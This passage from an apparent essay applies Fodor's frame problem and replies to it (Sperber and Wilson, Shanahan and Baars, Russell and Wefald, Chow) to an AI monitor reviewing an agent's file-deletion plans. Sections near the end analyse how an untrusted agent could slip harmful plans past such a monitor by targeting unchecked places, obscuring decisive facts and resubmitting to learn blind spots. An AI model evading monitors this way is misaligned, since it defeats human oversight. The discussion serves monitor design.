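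5. A computation therefore either ignores whatever depends on the whole body of belief, or has to go through all of it.
6. Going through all of it takes too long. Going through a part of it requires some way to choose the part, and that is the problem of relevance again.
7. So no computation of this kind can judge what matters both well and in reasonable time.

"Computation of this kind" means classical computation, in which a program applies rules to sentence-like symbols. Fodor had been the leading defender of the theory that the mind is such a program. He thought people do judge what matters well and in reasonable time, so he concluded that the theory fails for this part of the mind. He offered no alternative theory and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considered it a mystery how thinking could be "simultaneously feasible and abductive and mechanical", where "abductive"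 refers to inferring the best explanation of what one knows.

The argument is a more serious problem for a monitor than for psychology. A psychologist who accepts it can give up the idea that the mind is a classical program, but a monitor built as a classical program would be unable to do its job.

### Whether local rules can respond to the whole

The step most open to attack is the one from local form to the claim that a program must ignore whatever depends on the whole. Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. The sentence expressing the thought has the same form in both cases. Fodor reasons that if its effect on a plan came from a fixed feature of the sentence, it would add the same complexity to every plan.

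Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply that this confuses what a thing contributes with the result of contributing it. A gram of matter has the same mass wherever one puts it. It would have almost no effect on the moon's size if added to the moon, but it may have an enormous effect on a star on the verge of collapse. Fodor discusses the sentence "John loves Mary", which adds three words to any text. Whether the new total is odd or even depends on how many words the text already had. Fodor agrees that the sentence's contribution is constant, but denies that simplicity works in the same way.

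He might have meant that a belief must add a constant amount to a plan's complexity, because beliefs and plans are simple in the same sense. Ludwig and Schneider answer with a drawing in which a figure's complexity is the number of its sides. Filling the notch of an L-shaped figure with a square reduces its sides from six to four, but attaching the same square to the side of a larger square increases the number of sides. So the part and the whole can have the same kind of complexity without the part adding a constant amount.

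They also find that Fodor's definition defeats his argument. He defines the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines, for any theory, how much the belief complicates that theory. A property defined this way stays the same whatever theory the belief is added to, so it is the kind of fixed property that a computation can use.

A plan checker of the kind described earlier needs little to judge relevance. Its model lists wind as a condition of "sail" but not of "drive". When the program compares the sentence "no wind tomorrow" with the conditions of each plan, it finds a conflict only in the plan to sail. Each comparison is local, and the sentence never changes. The tape drive is no different in principle, although a program would need many more rules.

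Ludwig and Schneider think it likely, though not proved, that all thinking depends on the fixed form of symbols. They treat this as an empirical question, and their reason is that science has so far always been able to explain what a thing does in a larger system by properties it has independently of that system. Kepler's laws, for example, apply to planets, and a body is a planet only in relation to a star. Physicists later explained these laws with more basic ones that do not mention planets.

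If this is right, a program can respond to properties of the whole, and the remaining question is how long it takes. Ludwig and Schneider distinguish the issue about form, which they call the globality problem, from the issue about time, which they call the relevance problem. They regard the globality problem as a failed objection of principle. The relevance problem remains even if the globality problem is resolved, but they see it as an unsolved empirical puzzle that further research may solve. Schneider (2007), in *Yes, it does*, likewise calls relevance a serious research issue that does not justify Fodor's pessimism.

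Dietrich and Fields quote a passage from Fodor's 1987 essay in which he imagines a notation so well designed that the shortest description of the world is always the best theory available. A program could then compare theories with little computation, by counting symbols. But the notation would need short words for everything that matters and no short words for things like fridgeons, and Fodor remarks that by the time we have such a notation, most of science will be finished. The designer of a monitor faces the same obstacle when choosing its vocabulary.

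### How much there is to go through

A monitor can quickly test every stored fact individually, but it would miss problems that depend on a combination of facts. Suppose it has access to 100,000 facts and can test a million a second. It could check whether each one makes the clean-up unacceptable in a tenth of a second. But it would pass over the lawyer's email, which does not mention the folder, and the planning note, because each matters only in combination with the other and the folder's name.

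Testing combinations takes much longer. The monitor could test all of the about 5 billion pairs among 100,000 facts in an hour and a half. It would need more than five years to test the about 170 trillion groups of three, including the one that contains the legal hold.

The Quinean part grows even faster. A body of belief should at least be consistent, meaning that all of it could be true at once. The textbook way to test this is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic facts that the beliefs are about. With *n* independent facts the table has 2ⁿ rows, so ten facts need 1,024 rows and thirty need about a billion. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even running for 20 billion years, then the estimated age of the universe, it could not finish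 the table for 138 independent facts. It would check only about 10⁴¹ of the roughly 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows.

Cherniak's example rules out only one method of checking whether beliefs are consistent, which is to write out a full truth table, and nobody does that in practice. If the 138 facts fall into fourteen groups of ten or fewer, and no belief connects one group with another, fourteen small tables with at most 14,336 rows in total can replace the full one. Most of a person's beliefs are loosely connected in this way. Modern solvers exploit this structure and often handle problems with many thousands of facts, although in the worst case they too can take exponentially long.

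Isotropy limits how much this helps. A designer might reasonably put facts about disks in one group and facts about lawsuits in another, check each separately, and find both consistent. The conflict between deleting run_0417 and obeying the lawyer appears only when something connects the two groups, and the planning note that connects them belongs to neither.

A program could look for such connections with an index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reply to Fodor, using the example of an internet search engine. A search engine can find the pages that contain both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second, because it has already listed the pages where each word occurs and only has to compare two lists. It is fast even though it can draw on everything in its store, so a process does not have to be encapsulated to be tractable.

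The Encyclopedia answers that the real issue is how a system would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task, not how quickly it could access information about them. On the server, a search for "legal hold" would find the email at once, but only a monitor that already treats legal holds as relevant to deletions would make that search.

This answer is good but incomplete, because a program can also follow connections without knowing where they lead. It could search for "0417", find the planning note, search for the names in the note, and so reach the email about Alder. That takes three searches instead of 170 trillion tests. But if each search returns fifty documents and the program follows all of them, it will have 125,000 documents after the third round. Besides the lawyer's email, these might include a lunch menu from a café in Alder Street and an invoice for April.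 The program still has to tell the email from the menu, and if it examines every document in turn to do so, it is working like Dennett's R2D1. An index makes it practical to find candidates, but most of what Fodor found puzzling is how to choose among them.

### How well people judge relevance

Fodor's argument also depends on the claim that people succeed where computation fails. In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, Samuels (2010) argues that philosophers have conflated several problems. Some arise only under highly implausible assumptions about how much people can do, and others only under equally implausible assumptions about what the classical theory is committed to. The rest are hard research questions that any account of thinking has to answer, so they are not objections to the classical theory in particular.

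Pinker (2005), in *So how does the mind work*, makes the first kind of complaint. He objects that Fodor takes science as his model of how people think, when science is the work of a whole community over millennia. Biologists took generations to find the connection between Mendel and Darwin, for example. If common sense is much less impressive than science, there may be no gap between what people do and what programs can do.

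Dietrich and Fields go further and argue that nothing could be isotropic and Quinean in Fodor's sense. An isotropic reasoner must never leave out evidence arbitrarily. But it can rarely tell in advance which evidence is relevant, so it must either consider every fact in the universe or leave some out by a rule that may discard the wrong ones. A reasoner that follows such a rule has limited access to information, and so counts as a module. A Quinean reasoner must check all its beliefs against each new discovery, which nobody could do, because people can produce beliefs on demand, without limit. For example, people believe that it is dark inside their livers and that there are no horses on the moon, although most have never thought about either.

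Dietrich and Fields conclude that people do not have these properties either, and that psychologists should stop treating human intelligence as an approximation to ideal rationality. They extend the result to every physical system, relying on Fields's argument that quantum mechanics allows a computational description of any measurable behaviour.

Dietrich and Fields's case depends on a strict reading of "isotropic". Fodor wrote of a fair sample of the evidence that is "available and relevant", which could mean evidence the reasoner already has. Dietrich and Fields reject this reading because what a reasoner happens to have is itself arbitrary, but their standard is then very demanding, since an isotropic reasoner must leave out nothing relevant. People do not meet that standard, so their success gives us no reason to think that anything does. On a looser reading, an isotropic reasoner can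 bring any stored fact to bear, though it never brings them all. People are plausibly isotropic in this sense, but so is any program with a good index, so the argument has trouble on this reading too.

This does not remove the puzzle, because people still find the relevant fact more often than chance would explain. In *Classical computational models*, Samuels treats relevance as a genuine concern for the classical approach, unlike several other famous objections. He writes that it is implausible that people survey all their beliefs, since they lack the time and computing power. They must use some process that needs less of both, and many people doubt that it can be described in classical terms.

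Dietrich and Fields suggest a "promiscuous" process that compares a new idea with other beliefs almost indiscriminately, guided by slight similarities such as shared words. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers thinks that a mind made of modules could be flexible if sentences of natural language combined the modules' outputs. Another mechanism would generate new suppositions, and the principles people already use to interpret speech and judge testimony would select among them. He argues that this could all be tractable.

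A person in the monitor's place might also miss the hold. The researcher who asked for the disk space had not seen the lawyer's email and would probably have approved the deletion. Stephens (2014) notes that, according to numerous empirical studies, people revise their beliefs in ways that fall hopelessly short of the coherence that standard norms of rationality require. Since people ordinarily make such mistakes, a monitor's missing the hold would not be evidence that computers lack an ability that people have. Whether the mistake is acceptable depends on what the monitor is for.

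### When to stop thinking

In the 1987 essay, Fodor puts the difficulty in a more practical form, which he calls "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He writes that the frame problem is Hamlet's problem from an engineer's perspective. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call this the loosest and grandest of the reinterpretations of the frame problem. They accept a critic's point that their own theory of how people select relevant information does not solve the problem as Fodor defines it. They think he has framed the problem wrongly, but that his underlying concerns deserve an answer.

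A monitor faces Hamlet's problem once it has checked, say, forty effects of the clean-up and found them all harmless, because the next one might change its verdict. The monitor could weigh the effort of another check against the chance that the check will change the verdict. But to estimate that chance, it has to estimate how likely it is that one of the unexamined effects is relevant.

A designer may cut the checking short by setting a limit of forty checks. People also stop early and make mistakes as a result, so it is hard to call the limit irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fodor's response that somebody still has to decide where to set the limit and which forty effects to check. That decision is a judgement of relevance. Those who think good heuristics are enough reply that a limit can work well even if nobody can justify where it was set or which effects were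 chosen.

### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If Fodor's remaining difficulty is about time, an infinitely fast computer would overcome it, but Dreyfus's argument, if sound, applies even to that computer.

Dreyfus's argument starts from the fact that relevance depends on context, as it did for the robot with the cup. A programmer can write rules that state what is relevant in each context, but the program then has to recognise which context it is in, and it can do that only from features of the situation. Every situation has countless features, and which of them indicate the context depends on a broader context, which the program also has to recognise. Dreyfus concludes, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the AI researcher faces "a regress of contexts".

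On the server, the regress might start with a rule that legal holds matter when a plan destroys business records. To apply it, the monitor must identify deleting run_0417 as destroying business records and not just tidying up. That depends on what the run was for, so the monitor needs a second rule about when a run's purpose matters. The second rule makes sense at a company that might be sued over its models, but not on a student's laptop. The monitor must therefore identify what sort of organisation is using it, and for that it needs a rule about which features of an organisation to look at.

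One reply is that the regress ends when it reaches something the designer can supply. For example, the people who install a monitor can tell it whether it is in a company or on a laptop. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes classical researchers who expect every such regress to end. Dreyfus answers that classical AI has succeeded only in narrow domains such as chess, whereas people cope with an open-ended and changing set of contexts. This disagreement is partly about how narrow a monitor's work is. An installer can tell the monitor today that it works for a software company, but not that the company will buy a hospital in March, after which some of the files on the same disk will be patients' records.

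A second reply starts from the observation that people do recognise contexts. If recognising a context always required a rule, and choosing that rule required recognising a broader context, nobody could ever begin. Dreyfus accepts this and infers that people do not work by such rules. On his view, which he takes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, a person is always in some situation and responds to what it calls for without first identifying it from a list of features. If so, the regress argument applies only to a design in which explicit rules select everything that counts. It leaves open whether a machine could begin with some sensitivity to its surroundings that no rule had to select. Those who think language models have learned what matters would say that training supplies that sensitivity.

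Michael Wheeler develops this argument in *Cognition in Context*, which divides the frame problem in two. The first problem is how a machine can act fluently and appropriately within a familiar kind of context, and the second is how it can adapt between contexts when the number of possible contexts is open-ended. Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms, each tuned to one kind of situation, can deal with the first. For the second, he looks to systems whose parts continuously influence one another, so that no part has a fixed role. He draws on robots like those Rodney Brooks built, which respond directly to their surroundings instead of consulting a stored description of them. Dreyfus agrees only in part. He says that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond to fixed features of their environment and not to changes in what those features mean.

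The division is useful for assessing monitors. Checking file operations during an ordinary week is a problem within a context, and a monitor with well-chosen checks may do it reliably. The purchase of the hospital creates a problem between contexts. The checks still work as designed, but they are no longer the right ones, and none of them will report this.

### Relevance and living things

Some recent writers think the difficulty arises because programs are not alive. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger, John Vervaeke and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only solve a problem that someone has already defined for it. An organism has to turn a vague predicament into a definite problem before any rule of inference can help. They think all organisms, even bacteria, can do this because they must constantly maintain themselves, and things in their surroundings matter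 to them by helping or threatening them. They argue that no formal procedure can completely capture this process, and that the agency and cognition of organisms are therefore fundamentally not computational.

Even if nothing can matter to a program, a program might still be able to find out what matters to somebody else. An auditor can tell which entries in a company's books are important without owning any shares, and a smoke detector responds to something that matters to the people in the house. The monitor's task is similar. The loss of the checkpoints matters to a court and a company, and the monitor only has to track their concerns. It might even be safer without concerns of its own, because a monitor that had to keep itself running could come to judge plans by whether they helped it do so.

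An algorithm may also be able to match the results of a process that is not itself an algorithm. For example, a program can forecast a storm's path, although the storm is not a computation. If Dietrich and Fields's claim about physical systems is correct, a computer could in principle simulate any measurable behaviour of an organism, including its behaviour when it finds something relevant.

Similar objections are not new, and they have had limited effect on the computational theory of cognition. Piccinini (2010), in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, considers a family of arguments that computation is not enough for cognition because it leaves out abduction, the body or the environment, and calls them all unsound. He points out that neural tissue in a dish exhibits many of its characteristic processes without a body. Müller, in *20 Years After The Embodied Mind*, suggests that arguments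 from embodiment led defenders of the computational view to retreat to positions that are easier to hold, but did not refute the view.

The part of Jaeger and colleagues' case about defining the problem does apply to a monitor. "Reject plans that are unacceptable" becomes a definite problem only when somebody decides what counts as unacceptable, such as breaking a legal hold. If only living things can do this, people will have to do it for the monitor, and do it again whenever circumstances change. The monitor could still be very good at applying their decisions in the meantime.

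### What would follow for a monitor

These arguments could support the modest conclusion that no practical monitor is guaranteed to find every relevant consequence, or the strong conclusion that no monitor can reliably find relevant consequences.

The modest conclusion does not need Fodor's claims about the form of symbols. Suppose a monitor reads some of the facts in its store and correctly accepts a plan. If one of the facts it did not read is replaced with a legal hold on the files, the monitor still reads the same facts and accepts the plan, this time wrongly. If the decisive fact could be anywhere, as isotropy assumes, only a monitor that reads everything can avoid this error, and even that monitor can miss facts that matter only in combination or that nobody has written down.

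The strong conclusion also requires that decisive facts follow no pattern. If they were scattered at random, a monitor that read 1,000 of 100,000 facts would find a given one only 1 percent of the time. But legal holds come from lawyers, and running jobs appear in a scheduler, so a monitor can have some idea where to look. None of the arguments shows that relevance lacks such patterns, and Fodor's premise that people judge relevance well suggests otherwise, since they could hardly do so without some pattern to use.

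How much the missing guarantee matters depends on how often the monitor misses a decisive fact and how much work each miss causes. Suppose that a monitor checks five places for every deletion (the hold notices, the job scheduler, the backup records, the register of who owns what and the list of open requests), and that 95 percent of the decisive facts are in one of them. If 10 plans in 10,000 deserve rejection, as in the earlier example, the monitor will accept one bad plan for every 20,000 plans it reviews. If each miss causes two hundred hours of work, the average is 36 seconds per plan, which most organisations would gladly accept.

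This calculation assumes that the harm in a bad plan is equally likely to be in any place, whether or not the monitor checks there. That is reasonable for an honest agent that makes mistakes. An agent that is trying to get a harmful plan accepted, and knows which five places the monitor checks, can look for a plan whose harm shows up only in a sixth. Such plans are rare among ordinary ones, but that would not matter, because the agent would be choosing them on purpose.

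## The view that good heuristics are enough

People approve plans every day after considering only a handful of consequences. They overlook some that matter, but most of the plans still turn out well. Defenders of heuristics, meaning quick procedures that usually give a good answer but don't guarantee one, conclude that Fodor set a standard nobody needs to meet. They argue that a monitor only needs to check sensible places and stop at a sensible point. It will sometimes miss something like the legal hold, and its designer has to make such misses rare enough, given the damage they do.

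### Thinking within limits

The economist Herbert Simon laid the groundwork for this view in the 1950s. He observed that real decision-makers have little time and limited powers of deliberation, and proposed studying "bounded rationality", which takes those limits into account. A reasoner that ignores them may find the right answer too late to use it. For example, Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, mention a chess program that would always find the correct move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

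Simon's work focused mainly on satisficing. A satisficer sets an "aspiration level" in advance and deliberates only until it finds a solution that reaches that level. Someone selling a car might decide to take the first offer above 4,000 euros, and then doesn't need to think about offers that haven't arrived. A satisficing monitor could accept a plan as soon as its risk estimate falls below the 0.5 percent in the earlier example.

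Satisficing lets the monitor stop, but it leaves open which facts to look at first and where to set the level.

### Relevance as effect against effort

In their 1996 paper on Fodor's frame problem, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson deny that people consider all the relevant evidence they have. Suppose you are choosing a main course for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, and has complained about always getting kedgeree, so you make osso bucco. This is reasonable, although you have years of other evidence about her tastes and have forgotten her remark that one can't find good veal any more.

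Sperber and Wilson define a piece of information as more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less mental effort it takes to process. They imagine a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "you have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it settles more for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a sentence saying that exactly one of these two claims is true: that you didn't win $500, and that 49 is not the square root of 2207. That sentence is logically equivalent to "You have won $500", but working this out takes effort.

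Nobody can know how relevant a fact is before processing it. Sperber and Wilson therefore suggest starting with whatever is easiest to notice and interpreting it with whatever comes to mind most readily. This can work because evolution and learning have shaped what people notice and recall. People attend more to sudden noises than to constant ones, and seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes. The same idea explains why nobody thinks about fridgeons. You can infer nothing further from a particle being a fridgeon, whereas if you learn that food is in a fridge, you can infer that it will keep longer.

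Sperber and Wilson answer Hamlet's problem by saying that people always have several lines of thought competing for attention. A line gets more effort while its effects increase and, after an initial grace period, less once they decline. The mind only has to be sensitive to these changes, not calculate them. They admit that such a process would let many unproductive thoughts run too long and would end some "with great hidden potential" too early. They add that this is why one person's chance of making a scientific discovery is so slim.

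A monitor that worked this way would probably find the colleague's job, because it would start with the dataset's path, search for scripts that contain the path, and see at once that one of them runs at 2 a.m. It would be much more likely to miss the lawyer's email. The planning note that assigns the April runs to the Alder project doesn't affect the verdict until the monitor has also read that email, so a process that follows increasing effects might stop at the note.

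The paper answers *Context selection and the frame problem*, a commentary by Chiappe and Kukla. They object that Sperber and Wilson assume memory is organised in chunks of related information but don't say what goes into each chunk, so they could tailor the chunks to fit any result. Sperber and Wilson concede that they have no theory of memory of their own, but reply that psychologists can test for particular chunks by experiment. In a monitor, somebody has to build the chunks. If its records connect "delete" with "legal hold", the hold is easy to find.

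### Frugal search

Fodor inferred that a fast process must be encapsulated, meaning that it has access to only a limited body of information. The philosopher Peter Carruthers replies that it only has to be frugal, using little information on each occasion. A librarian who opens three books per question can work in a library of any size, and no book has to be off limits. On Carruthers's account, the mind's modules run quick searches with simple stopping rules.

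Stephens (2008), in *How to Stop Thinking*, defends a version of this account with the example of choosing shoes. People consider the weather, the destination and whether the shoes match, but never who stitched the soles. Stephens acknowledges that Carruthers may rely too heavily on "context" to explain this, which could make the explanation circular, much as in Dreyfus's regress. Stephens tries to avoid this problem by drawing on how listeners work out what a speaker means.

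Carruthers draws on the "fast and frugal" heuristics of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer for specific search rules. For instance, if someone is asked which of two foreign cities is larger and has heard of only one, they can name that one. The philosopher Sheldon Chow objects in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (2013) that such rules work best for choosing between two unfamiliar options, which is a small part of what people do.

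A monitor chooses between two options, so it might use a rule of this kind. It could accept any plan that deletes nothing, accept a deletion if a second copy exists, and otherwise reject the plan if the folder's project is under a legal hold. The rule is fast and could work on any folder in the company, but its few checks may not cover the consequences that matter. For example, it would accept a plan that only moved the dataset, and the colleague's job would fail.

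### Specialists that compete

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars think that Fodor and Dennett pictured the wrong kind of machine. Dennett's robots have one central process that takes up implications one at a time. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, propose to distribute the work of finding what matters among many processes. The process that needs the information then doesn't have to go and look for it. Their design works in a cycle:

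1. Many specialist processes run at the same time, and each watches for one kind of thing.
2. A specialist that finds something assigns a number to how relevant its finding is in the current situation.
3. A selection mechanism picks the finding with the highest number and puts it in a shared store, the global workspace.
4. The workspace broadcasts the finding to all the specialists.
5. The specialists react to the broadcast, and the cycle starts again.

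Shanahan and Baars illustrate this with an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A central process would have to check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In their design, a specialist process that is always checking for elephant shapes responds as soon as the blot appears.

The legal hold is the kind of case this design handles best. Suppose the workspace first broadcasts that the plan deletes run_0417. The disk specialist responds with the folder's size, and the project records specialist responds with the planning note's information that the run was for Alder. The information about Alder is selected over the folder's size, and the workspace broadcasts that the plan deletes records of Alder. The legal notices specialist, which found nothing in the first round, now matches the name with the lawyer's email. The system has combined three facts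 in two rounds without testing 170 trillion groups of three, and no process needed prior information that lawyers are relevant to disk space.

Shanahan and Baars support the claim about speed with programs that reason by analogy. Fodor regarded analogy as the extreme case of thought that can draw on anything. One program, MAC/FAC, first compares the current problem with every stored case using a quick, crude test, then examines the few best matches carefully. If each stored case has its own matcher and all the matchers run at once, the time needed does not grow with the number of cases. An earlier program, ARCS, scales much worse, because the time it needs can grow with the square of the number of cases and the fourth power of their size.

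Parallel hardware finishes the comparisons sooner but doesn't reduce their number. A million matchers still make a million comparisons, most of them pointless, so the system does what R2D1 did, only all at once. That may be acceptable for a monitor, since simple comparisons use few resources on modern computers.

Shanahan and Baars go too far when they conclude that the "spectre of the frame problem is dissolved", because each specialist still has to rate its own finding, and that rating is a judgement of relevance. If the disk specialist rated "the second disk will be 71 percent full" above the planning note, the workspace would broadcast the disk finding, and the specialist for legal notices would find nothing to match. The system would also miss the hold if it had no specialist for legal notices. Shanahan and Baars cite dozens of brain-imaging studies in which consciously perceived stimuli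 activate widespread areas, while matched unconscious ones activate only local areas. These studies support the idea that brains broadcast information, but they are not evidence that the specialists rate relevance well.

### When another check is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a more exact answer to when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to work from the 1960s, including the statistician I. J. Good's proposal for controlling search in chess. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general method around 1990. Their rule is to keep thinking while the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time and computation it takes.

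For a monitor that will accept a plan unless it finds something wrong, let *p* be the chance that the plan contains a serious harm, *d* the chance that a check finds the harm if it is there, *H* the size of the harm and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth running if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose each check of the server plan uses resources worth 5 units, and wrongly stopping tonight's training run would lose 5,000. The plan has a 2 percent chance of doing harm worth 1,000, and the first check has a 60 percent chance of finding that harm if it exists. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12 units, more than the 5 it uses, so the monitor should run it. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to about 1 percent. The next check covers a less likely place and has only a 20 percent chance of finding the harm. It is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2 units, less than it uses, so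 the monitor should stop checking and accept the plan.

If the harm is 100,000 units instead, the same two checks are worth 1,200 and 200 units, and the monitor should run both. If each further check is a tenth as likely to find the harm as the one before it, and the chance of harm stays near 1 percent, the third check is worth 20 units and the fourth 2. The monitor should therefore stop after three checks, two more than when the harm was a hundred times smaller.

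The calculation changes if wrongly rejecting the plan would lose only 50 units. With a 2 percent chance of losing 100,000, the monitor should reject the plan before running any check. The first check now has no value, because even a clean result would leave an expected loss of about 800 units and the monitor would still reject. A check could change the verdict, and so have value, only if it found more than about 97.5 percent of such harms.

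The rule tends to stop too early when it is applied one check at a time because, as Hay and colleagues explain, changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the folder belongs to a project under legal hold, with a harm of 1,000 units. The monitor has to find the project's name in one place and search the mail for it in another, and each step takes effort equivalent to 5 units. Neither step can change the verdict by itself, so each appears worthless and the monitor stops, even though the two together are worth 20 units and take only 10. Hay and colleagues also prove that the one-step rule never stops too late, since whenever it favours another computation, the best possible policy computes too.

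They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing for certain whether the server plan is harmful would be worth 20 units when the harm is 1,000, so the best policy runs at most four checks on average. When the harm is 100,000 and a wrong rejection costs 5,000, the limit is 400. A particular case can take more checks, but the best policy is certain to stop eventually. A reasoner that knows the probabilities and costs can therefore solve Hamlet's problem in principle.

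A rough heuristic can work well in practice. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. Yet their Othello program, which used it, soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Othello has fixed rules and a complete list of legal moves, though, so the program did not have to determine whether anything outside the game mattered.

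### Fodor's rejoinder

The monitor's calculation used a 2 percent chance of harm and a 60 percent chance of finding it. Estimating these numbers requires knowing roughly what could go wrong and where it would show. Fodor makes this complaint about heuristics in general. Before a reasoner can use a heuristic, it has to decide which one suits the case, and anything it knows might bear on that decision. Using a second heuristic to choose the first raises the same difficulty. He also objects that rules such as "leave alone whatever the situation doesn't affect" assume that someone has worked out what belongs to the situation.

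Choosing the best computation at every step does run into this trouble. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem, and Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, likewise call the optimal choice intractable. But a program can run a procedure without having chosen it. A monitor can search the legal notices whenever it sees a delete command, just as a person blinks at a jabbing finger without first considering other responses. A few features of the problem can trigger a procedure, or the designer can build one in. The monitor will make a mistake when the procedure is the wrong one, as it sometimes will be, but there is no regress of decisions about what to compute.

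Russell and Subramanian therefore move the choice from the program to its designer, who looks for the program that performs best on the available hardware across all the situations it is likely to face. The designer can spend months on this and has to do it only once. The estimates can also come from experience. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) suggests analysing past problem-solving offline to guide decisions made under time pressure. Lieder and colleagues train a program to estimate what a computation is worth, using the fact that the true value lies between the computation's one-step value and the value of perfect information. In the example with the project's name, those limits are 0 and 20 units.

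This stops the regress, but Fodor can still ask how the designer knew what was relevant. Chow thinks the usual replies don't answer this question. A reasoner that considered only the top three items on its grocery list would be fast but almost always useless. Satisficing leaves the same question open until someone explains where the aspiration level comes from and how the reasoner recognises that it has reached it. When defenders of heuristics point to successful programs, Chow answers that the programmers had already worked out which information was relevant to which task.

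However, Chow also rejects Fodor's conclusion. He distinguishes making sure that one has missed nothing relevant, which people rarely attempt and do not achieve, from recalling useful information at the right time, which they do well. He attributes this ability to how their knowledge is organised. Someone looking for a Sherlock Holmes story among hundreds of books can find the right shelf in a few glances if the books are arranged by author or genre, but no search method will work nearly as well if they are in random order. On this account, heuristics succeed because they work on well-organised information. How human memory achieves that organisation remains an open question for psychology.

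Chow's conclusion seems right. If the company keeps a register of legal holds by project and a list of which runs belong to which project, a monitor can find the problem with run_0417 in two lookups. But even a much cleverer monitor may miss it if the same facts are scattered across emails and planning notes. Chow adds a qualification that weakens the comparison with people, however. In high-stakes reasoning, such as in science and philosophy, "good enough" may no longer be good enough, and people change their standards and make slow progress.

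### When the heuristic belongs to a monitor

Everyday heuristics survive because they work in most cases, but most cases may account for very little of the damage a monitor is meant to prevent. Suppose 100 plans in 10,000 are harmful. Ninety-nine of them would each do 100 units of damage, and one would do a million. A monitor that catches the ninety-nine and misses the last catches 99 percent of the harmful plans but prevents about 1 percent of the damage.

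Experience is also a poor guide to such cases. If one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, there is a 90 percent chance that a record of 1,000 past plans contains no example. A monitor that used such a record to learn where to look would learn nothing about the harm that matters most. Sperber and Wilson's defence of salience has the same limit, because they claim only that noticeable things are more likely to be relevant on average.

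Sperber and Wilson's lottery example suggests another weakness. An agent that wants a harmful plan accepted could write a description like the sentence about the square root of 2207, which is accurate but makes the decisive fact hard to extract. A monitor that drops a line of thought when the effort exceeds the effect would drop this one. Sperber and Wilson point out that communication among people raises expectations of relevance, and a listener can usually rely on them, but a monitor can't do so with an agent it doesn't trust.

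Rejected plans also come back. An agent can revise a plan and resubmit it many times in an afternoon. Suppose every version is still harmful and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* versions gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10 percent after ten submissions, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. To keep the total at 1 percent over 100 submissions, the monitor could afford to miss only about one harmful version in 10,000.

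The misses may not be independent. If the agent resubmits an identical plan and the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, the later attempts add no risk. A monitor that samples its checks at random gives the agent a new chance each time. Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, argues that a mind built from modules and heuristics will have systematic patterns of breakdown. A monitor built the same way might too. Suppose it misses every version of the plan for 1 percent of harmful goals and catches every version for the rest. Its miss rate per submission is still 1 percent, but after 100 submissions for the same goal, the chance that a harmful plan has got through is also only 1 percent. A test that measured only the rate per submission could not distinguish this monitor from one whose misses are independent, which has a 63 percent chance of letting a harmful plan through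 in 100 submissions.

Dependence can also raise the risk if each rejection teaches the agent something about what the monitor looks for, which makes later versions harder to catch. If the chance of a miss starts at 1 percent and rises by one point with each submission, a harmful version has about a 90 percent chance of getting through within twenty submissions, compared with 18 percent if the chance of a miss stays at 1 percent. An agent that finds a systematic blind spot can use it again for other plans.

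Many revisions are made in good faith. If the monitor rejects the clean-up because of the legal hold, and the agent's next version copies the checkpoints to tape before deleting them, the monitor may well be right to accept that version. But a rejection is still evidence about the next version. Suppose it raises the chance that the new version causes harm from 2 percent to 20 percent, the harm would be 1,000 units, and the other figures are as before. The first check is worth 120 units. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm is still about 9 percent, so a second check is worth 18 units and the monitor should run it. A monitor that treated the resubmission as a new plan would stop after the first check.

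## The view that language models have learned what matters

Every monitor described so far depends on a person who has already judged what matters, whether by choosing 200 fluents, naming five places to check or building a specialist for legal notices. Defenders of language models think that a model can learn much of this judgment in training. People have written a great deal about what they did, what went wrong and what they wished they had checked. A model trained on that writing may acquire a sense of relevance that nobody has managed to write down as rules. If you ask a current model what to check before deleting old files from a company's server, it will probably mention backups, running jobs and legal holds, and it probably won't mention the fan in the server rack.

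### What a model can learn from text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, it receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A second program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", for which a model might rate "be" the most likely next token.

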